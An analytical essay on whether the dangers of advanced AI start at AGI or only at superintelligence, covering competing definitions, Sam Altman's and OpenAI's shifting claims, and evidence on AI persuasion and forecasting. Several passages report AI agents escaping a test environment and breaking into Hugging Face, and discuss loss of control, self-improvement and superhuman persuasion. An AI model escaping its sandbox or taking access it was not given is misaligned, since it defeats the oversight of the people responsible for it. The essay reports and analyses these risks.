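# Whether the dangers of advanced AI begin at AGI or only at superintelligence

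## What do AGI and superintelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that far surpasses humans across virtually all of them. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build AGI within the coming decade, but neither term has a settled meaning. Researchers disagree about which humans to compare AI with and which tasks should count.

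How people define AGI affects the dispute about when the dangers begin. In December 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AGI could arrive with the world going on much as before, that development would continue for a long time between AGI and superintelligence, and that many safety concerns do not arise at AGI. His claim is partly a forecast, but it also depends on what "AGI" means, and people have used the word both for the chatbots of 2023 and for machines that could do most of the work in an economy.

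*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel's circle wanted a name for machines that could think about anything, and expected such machines to surpass people. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Musser writes that people have since come to conflate generality with superhuman ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

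### Three standards for AGI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding definition because a system has to do better than people without somebody steering each step.

The main attraction of defining AGI by economic value, as OpenAI does, is that economic value can be measured. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see two drawbacks. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. And if a system must earn money to qualify, a law or social taboo could keep a fully capable machine from counting as AGI. The definition also leaves unclear whether "work" includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues suspect it does not, since OpenAI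 closed its robotics division in 2021.

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on generality, the range of non-physical tasks the system can do (including learning new skills), and on performance, which from Level 2 up is a percentile of skilled adults. The comparison includes only people who have the skill in question, so an AI's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers.

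| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues rate an AI system by the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions of AGI, and they match the OpenAI Charter's definition to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. They don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass, but they guess it will be very high and short of 100%.

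The third standard is the ordinary person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, uses "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning one at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with Competent AGI, but the two standards use different medians. Morris and colleagues take the median of people who can already do the task, while Genewein and colleagues take the median individual among today's humans. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray or write a compiler, so on specialised work a system could easily outperform the median person and still fall short of the median person who can do that work.

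Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, turn the ordinary-person standard into a test. They split cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the share of people the AI beats in each faculty. A score below the median in even one faculty counts as a significant weakness. This is stricter than a standard that covers only "most" tasks, though the people in the comparison are less expert.

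### Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation, though none of them needs to be smarter than a human. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it could grasp things people could not, however long they worked at them. The speed and collective forms suit software especially well, because its owner can move it to faster hardware or copy it along with its memories.

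Genewein and colleagues instead set a single high bar. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. It must do so on virtually any task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts' work adds up to hundreds of thousands of expert-years, about what an entire research field or a large corporation could muster. They may use only the technology of 2010, so they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

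This is a much higher bar than the one in the last row of the table above, where a system need only outperform each human individually. Genewein and colleagues chose it partly to avoid deciding whether a million copies of one model count as an individual or a group. They concede that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, and they place it between their AGI and their ASI. "Superintelligence" could therefore mean a system that outperforms any individual human or one that outperforms a whole organization.

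### A continuum, and a jagged one

AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) are regions on a continuum. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores an agent π by its performance across all computable environments μ, giving more weight to simpler ones: Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ). Here V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The score has no threshold at the human level or anywhere else, so Genewein and colleagues think AGI and ASI don't need exact borders, only a large gap between them.

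Real systems do not climb this scale evenly. Their ability is jagged, meaning that it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and the peaks are hard to predict from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks while failing simpler ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) concludes that AI had passed documented expert baselines on bounded, well-specified tasks that someone can check, while people still led in reliability over long stretches of work, real novelty, calibration (knowing how far to trust one's own answer), efficient learning and physical skill.

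Jaggedness affects the dispute about danger in two ways. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are, so "human-level" AI would never have had a human's mix of abilities. Skills may also arrive in a dangerous order. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system might score poorly overall and still be dangerous, which is a reason to doubt that any average score tracks risk very well.

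### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI began rolling out a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived'*, 2026). Huang is not a neutral judge, since, as he pointed out, Astra was trained on Nvidia's hardware.

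Astra falls short of the Charter's standard, or at least nobody has shown that it meets it. According to OpenAI's own figures, listed by Live Science, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on a test of multistep business workflows and 57.9% on a test of complex system administration and software engineering. The independent firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than it on customer support and reasoning over long documents. This ranking compares models with each other, so it does not settle whether Astra beats the people who do these jobs. Still, a system that fails more than half of its business workflows is unlikely to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

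Whether Astra counts as AGI on the levels scale depends on the level. Its mathematics would probably earn Expert or better, and it could easily be argued that Astra is Competent AGI overall. The main difficulty is metacognition, which Morris and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for generality and which includes knowing when to ask for help. Astra's rate of hallucination, or confident falsehood, was 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests and 51% in those of Artificial Analysis, which had measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests evidently differ a great deal, but a system that hallucinates at the second rate does not know the limits of its knowledge. On this evidence, Astra does not reach Exceptional AGI, the level that matches the Charter.

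Astra does best when compared with the median person. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules players must work out, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. That weakens the July claim that people still learn more efficiently, at least for closed puzzles. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software wrapped around the model. It reached 62.7% when the harness carried forward only the notes Astra had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its tools, which supports using the higher score, though they admit that this approach resembles calling a person more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

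Even so, ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised the model as a "meaningful step change" in OpenAI's launch announcement, but wrote separately that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Burnell and colleagues had warned in March 2026 that existing tests leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so no one can yet fill in all ten rows of their profile for any model. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as not yet general enough, though they already cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI.

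By a lower standard than any of these, AGI arrived years ago. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the language models of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI, because, as Agüera y Arcas now tells Musser, mastering language opens up an unlimited range of requests. Morris and colleagues reply that generality without reliable performance is not enough. In 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all at UC San Diego, took up the question of whether AGI had arrived in an invited comment in *Nature*. In the university's own account, Erika Johnson discusses their case alongside Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, and declares that this future "is here".

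In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Marcus objects that much of the argument of Chen and his co-authors rests on benchmarks, which measure particular abilities under controlled conditions and so miss the generality that "AGI" originally referred to. Others point to missing abilities. Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Goertzel has tried Astra and says it does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster. On tasks where that is true, Astra is close to Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In an interview that April, he had named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved.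 According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Altman told a podcast that AGI is "sort of" here, or close, and also that the term is "irrelevant" marketing.

### What the choice of bar decides

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI does AI research and produces better AI, which then does that research better or faster. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems, whether because the systems seize power or because people gradually hand decisions over to them.

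If the chatbots of 2023 count as AGI, then AGI arrived and ordinary life carried on, which makes it easy to conclude that AGI brings little danger. The Charter's definition does not support that conclusion. AI research is itself economically valuable work, most of it done at a computer, so a system that outperforms humans at most such work could very likely do AI research too. "Most" does permit exceptions, but because AI abilities are uneven, a system might also become an excellent AI researcher while it still fails at customer support, and so before anybody calls it AGI. Morris and colleagues place the Charter's definition at the level they call Exceptional AGI, and they expect many of the existential risks to emerge at that level and at superintelligence. A person can therefore believe both that AGI is fairly harmless and that it could set off recursive self-improvement, without noticing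 that the two beliefs use different meanings of AGI.

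## What did Sam Altman claim, and does OpenAI still hold it?

In an interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024, Sam Altman said that "a lot of the safety concerns" OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, The Verge, 2024). He guessed that OpenAI would reach AGI earlier than most people expected, and that it would "matter much less" than they supposed. He said the world would go on mostly as before after AGI, though with faster growth, and that there would be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

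The remark combines three claims:

- AGI can arrive with the world mostly unchanged. Altman's reason was that society has a lot of inertia, so economic disruption would take longer than people expect. He limited this to "the first couple of years", after which "maybe a lot changes".
- A long continuation separates AGI from superintelligence.
- Many safety concerns do not arise at AGI.

These claims are independent. Slow economic change, for example, does not show that risk is low. An economy takes years to change because many firms and offices have to change how they work, but a single AI system, or one person using it, can cause an accident or an attack. Somebody could use an AI model to shut down hospitals that still run last decade's software, even if the world had gone on in mostly the same way until then.

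If the continuation from AGI to superintelligence is long, people get time to study stronger and stronger systems before superintelligence arrives. But any danger that begins at AGI lasts for all those years, and more people probably hold the systems each year. If the continuation is short, dangers that begin only at superintelligence follow AGI almost at once, so the delay hardly helps.

Altman did not tell Sorkin which concerns he meant. A month later, TIME reported, he told Bloomberg that he still expected serious or potentially serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and that he found long-term risks harder to imagine precisely. So he presumably meant that the long-term dangers, such as people losing control of AI, would come later than AGI. He never claimed that AGI would be safe.

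Altman's listeners may have understood something bolder. The New York Times introduced the recording, DealBook Summit's *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), by defining AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Such a machine could do AI research or plan a break-in. The claim that it would matter little is much harder to believe than the same claim about a somewhat better chatbot.

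### What OpenAI wrote in 2023

Less than two years before the summit, OpenAI had described the arrival of AGI differently. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and warns that it would bring a serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents and disruption to society. OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI and its successors were fictitious, but said it would operate "as if these risks are existential", and it made no exception for the first AGI.

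In its 2023 essay, OpenAI had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and said progress might continue from there at the past decade's pace for a long time. But it added a qualification that Altman left out of his summit remark. It said that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages of the transition to go fast even if the early ones were slow.

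That qualification matters because OpenAI's safety strategy needed time. The company planned to release successive systems, learn from each one, and let governments and the public adjust while the stakes were relatively low. This plan works much better if new levels of ability arrive years apart than if the last few arrive together.

In 2023, OpenAI had already placed the worst outcomes at superintelligence. Its two examples of extraordinary harm were a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. In a 2015 essay, which TIME quotes, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December 2024, he therefore played down only the other harms on the 2023 list, the accidents and disruption that OpenAI had expected from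 AGI itself.

The closest written precedent for his remark is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman published in May 2023 with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. Companies working below "a significant capability threshold" would not need licences or audits. The founders thought the systems of 2023 posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and they worried that applying the same rules to everyone would distract from the systems above the threshold.

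This supports the view that the strictest measures should be reserved for superintelligence, but it is less reassuring than the 2024 remark. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, so inspections could begin while a company was still building its system. The founders described superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". But they also thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. If superintelligence came that soon, the entire transition from AGI to superintelligence would have to happen within the same decade.

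### Did OpenAI lower the bar?

Heath wrote that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use the word superintelligence for what they used to call AGI. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning to superintelligence. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* (2025) pointed out that his new goal sounded much like the old definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans".

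If Heath is right, the danger stayed at the same level of ability and only the name for that level changed. Altman's remark would then be consistent with the 2023 essay but close to trivial, because it would mean that fairly weak systems, which OpenAI now called AGI, would cause fairly few problems. It would give people who worried about AGI in the old sense no reason to worry less.

Critics saw a commercial reason for the change. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, and under their agreement it would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies never published the clause, but TIME reported that it defined AGI as a system that could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, then $100 billion. Citing The Information, TIME added that OpenAI's board could declare "sufficient AGI" at its "reasonable discretion".

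Heath called the clause an escape hatch that opened at AGI, not at superintelligence, so a company that wanted to leave the deal had a reason to call a modest system AGI. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives saw the clause as leverage for ending the deal or negotiating a better one. Beebom also suggests a second motive. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, arguing in part that its control of AGI without adequate safeguards could lead to catastrophe, and that argument sounds weaker if AGI matters little.

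The charge is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. If the reported profit test applied, playing down AGI would not have helped OpenAI meet it, because the company was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect a profit before 2029. The board's discretion supports the charge better, because a low public standard for AGI would make an early declaration look more reasonable. But according to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI had not built AGI and told excited fans to cut their expectations "100x".

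OpenAI and Microsoft have since signed a new agreement. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that it allows Microsoft to pursue AGI independently or with other partners. That leaves open whether a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would still end Microsoft's access. Altman's plainest statement that AGI had arrived came after this agreement, so wanting to get out of the old one can't fully explain it.

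Altman's own explanation is that the word had stopped being useful. In the January 2025 Bloomberg interview, he called AGI "a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* (2025) recounts that he preferred OpenAI's scale of five levels and remarked that you could find people who would call each level AGI. That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to Newsio (2025), he complained that companies and individuals defined it differently, and that even a sensible definition, AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, has problems because the nature of work keeps changing. He said the continuing exponential growth in what models can do was what mattered.

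Altman has a point about the definitions of AGI, which range from the chatbots of 2023 to systems better than nearly all professionals. But this also undermines his claim that the safety concerns don't arrive at the "AGI moment". Unless people can say when AGI arrives, they can't say which concerns arrive with it. And if ability keeps growing exponentially, there is no such moment. To say when a danger begins, people would have to describe the ability that produces it.

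### From AGI "whooshing by" to "a different league"

In December 2025 Altman told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He regretted that the field had never defined the term and proposed that people simply agree that "we built AGIs". He said these AGIs had not changed the world much but would in the long term. Less than a year earlier, he had denied having built one.

Altman proposed a definition of superintelligence so that the field would not repeat the mistake it made with AGI. Under his "candidate definition", as Windows Central quotes it, a superintelligence could do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person, even one using AI. Because the person may use AI, the standard rises as AI improves. A system would meet it only when a human leader added nothing to its work.

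A wide range of systems falls between the AGI that had whooshed by and this superintelligence. An AI could outperform every engineer at OpenAI and still not count as superintelligence if it could not yet run the laboratory. Serious dangers could therefore begin well before superintelligence, even if few came with AGI in this low sense. Many of the systems people worry about would fall in between, and Altman's remark about the AGI moment does not cover them.

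OpenAI gradually stopped relying on the term AGI in its writing. In April 2026 Altman published principles for the company, and TechRadar noted in *We will learn quickly and course correct* that they mentioned AGI only in passing. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, restates the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and adds that powerful systems must remain subject to human control.

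Altman's tone changed more sharply that summer, after AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called the episode OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint, and said his reaction was "we're in a different league now". He told Alex Heath in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* that OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run.

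Altman gave an interview to Axios on 2 September, the day before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that OpenAI's pace would from then on depend on progress in safety and in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He also said that things had "gone quite well so far" and that he didn't want to be too much of a "doomer".

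Nine days later, he gave a similarly mixed view to Fortune's editor-in-chief, saying that the world was "clearly, today, at a point on the curve with great potential and real risk" (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*). According to Mint's longer report of the interview, he also said that Astra was not an existential threat and that people could keep control even as AI approached superintelligence. But he said that no laboratory had solved alignment, and that he got nervous when he heard of people who thought they had solved it well enough to continue training. He said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk.

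Outsiders have little reason to accept the statement about Astra on Altman's word alone. He runs the company that sells the model and plans to take the company public, although he called the listing "ill-timed" and put it off until at least 2027. His admissions deserve somewhat more weight, because they invite regulation and came with costly delays. But his warning to Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" also advertised those models.

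### Which claims OpenAI still holds

OpenAI still broadly holds that AGI, by the undemanding definition Altman gave it in 2025, can arrive without changing the world much at first. But Altman himself expects this quiet period to end soon. On 1 December 2026, at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business, he said that progress had accelerated that year and that by the end of 2027 what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed" (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). If AGI arrived in about 2025, the end of 2027 is close to the "couple of years" he originally allowed for the quiet period. However, he was talking about expectations of AI, which can change much faster than an economy.

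Altman's claim of a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence still holds as a statement about ability, because he defines superintelligence as far above what he now calls AGI. It mostly no longer holds as a forecast of time. The forecast was never very long, since at about the time of the summit he was saying that superintelligence could come in "a few thousand days", and three thousand days is a little over eight years. By mid-2025 he was writing that "the takeoff has started", as TechRadar recalls, and in the Fortune interview he spoke of a new era of faster improvement from one model to the next. On 30 November 2026, when he proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, he wrote that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter was acceptable, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. I don't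 see a good way to reconcile "soon" with a long wait.

OpenAI has abandoned the broad version of the claim about safety. Brockman suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day say AGI arrived with that model. If he is right, serious safety concerns arrived by the time AGI did, and if AGI is still to come, they arrived before it. These concerns also go beyond people misusing AI. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing AI Futures* (September 2026) that "we must also be open to risks that do not originate with malicious humans" and cited the Hugging Face incident.

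Altman now also treats self-improvement, the qualification in the 2023 essay, as a present concern. At a Semafor conference in November, he said that fully autonomous AI development without human oversight was not currently safe, according to Mint's *'Heroes Have Flaws': Sam Altman on Huang*.

This leaves a narrower claim, that the danger to humanity's survival lies somewhere beyond Astra. Altman has not said how far beyond. He told Allen that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", so his reassurance covers the models OpenAI has released but not necessarily the ones it is building.

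## Could AGI arrive and the world change only in degree?

Altman's first claim, that AGI can arrive without changing much at first, has support from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton University computer scientists who otherwise share little of his outlook. They made the case in two 2025 essays, *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and *AGI is not a milestone*, in their own newsletter. They go further than Altman did, because they don't expect AI to suddenly transform the economy at any level of ability, including AGI. Some economists think growth could instead speed up about tenfold once machines can do all human work.

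A "normal" technology can still have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal, and electricity eventually changed almost everything. They expect AI's effects to build up over decades while people stay in control. So the disagreement is mainly about speed and whether people will still be doing essential work in the end.

### From ability to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread, which may require firms, laws and habits to change. In an example from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are the invention and AI code editors are the innovation. Adoption is individuals using the editors to make simple apps, and diffusion may eventually bring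 extreme personalisation of software.

Each process has its own speed limit. Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the task. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand their tests on real roads. Good results in development can also mislead. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

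Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Diffusion is usually the slowest part of technological change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, changed how they hired and trained people, and gave workers more autonomy. If AI follows the same pattern, an AGI released tomorrow would have little economic effect until companies built products with it and reorganised their work, as is true of weaker systems.

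Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people will keep moving to tasks that machines can't yet do, which changes what counts as economically valuable work. For this reason they call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether an AI meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter. However able an AI is, for example, it can't do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients. On this view, people could recognise AGI in the Charter's sense only in retrospect. Such an AGI also could not arrive quietly, since outperforming people across the economy would already be an enormous change. Altman's claim makes sense only if "AGI" describes what a system can do rather than its effect on the economy.

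The main disagreement is over whether a sufficiently able AI would still need all these steps. Narayanan debated this with Ajeya Cotra, who studies how fast AI is likely to progress, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside organisations. Cotra asked what would happen if models got better at transferring skills from areas where data is plentiful. A firm can take on an experienced employee in weeks without rebuilding its offices, and an AI that learned on the job as well as that employee would avoid much of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of such "drop-in replacements", and nobody has yet built one that works across many jobs.

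### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, and they replace it with "capability" and "power". Capability is an AI system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change one's environment, which for an AI system depends on what people allow it to do. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

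Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that people can build very capable AI and still deny it power, by giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They expect companies to do this mostly out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

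This distinction is useful, but AI systems can also gain power that nobody gave them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left their test environment without permission. A system that is good enough at finding software flaws can gain access that its owners tried to withhold, so the restrictions have to improve along with the system. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might bring sudden jumps, and they call for early-warning systems to detect it.

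Their optimism about control depends partly on their forecast that AI will far outperform people at few real-world tasks. They think that in many fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already close to that limit. Nobody can predict every election, for instance, however much they know. They named two fields in which to test this, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

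### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

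The human persuaders ranged from online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion on average, compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI moved people.

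| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

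Hackenburg and colleagues then tested why the AI won. It wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims in a conversation, instead of 37. Across people and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

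In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results do not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Their forecast covers only persuasion against a person's own interest, and changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice. They had also discounted charity tests in advance, arguing that people often give voluntarily. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and the software stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed the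 human persuaders.

The study weakens the reasoning behind the forecast more than the forecast itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed doesn't matter in most areas, and that trained people are already near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. In the study's conversations, the people were well short of that limit, and the AI's lead depended on its speed. A person using AI to draft replies might close the gap, but the AI would then be doing much of the persuading.

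### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting world events, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to whether any American state would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars and reckons it took him less than 150 hours. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

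This is a more direct test of the prediction, but the contest was not against the best human forecasters. Its questions also resolved within about four months, so it did not test forecasts over several years. And it gave the most points to entrants who were close to the right answer for longest, which favours a bot that can keep updating its forecasts. In the spring Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a simpler bot built on Claude ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, and all 32 who beat it were among the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

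In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI models were being compared with a fixed target. The objection is sound, though the company has an obvious interest in the matter. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI startups, makes a similar concession in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) and compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

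Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more confident. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he judges that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions matter most to anyone choosing a policy, and AI models had done significantly worse on them about a year earlier.

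AI has therefore roughly caught up with skilled forecasters, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms them, so this half of the prediction still holds. Even if it continues to hold, it may not mean much. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that performance in forecasting has an unusually low ceiling, and that chess, mathematics and programming are better guides to what AI will do elsewhere. It also expresses doubt that AI is superhuman at persuasion.

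### What firms have gained so far

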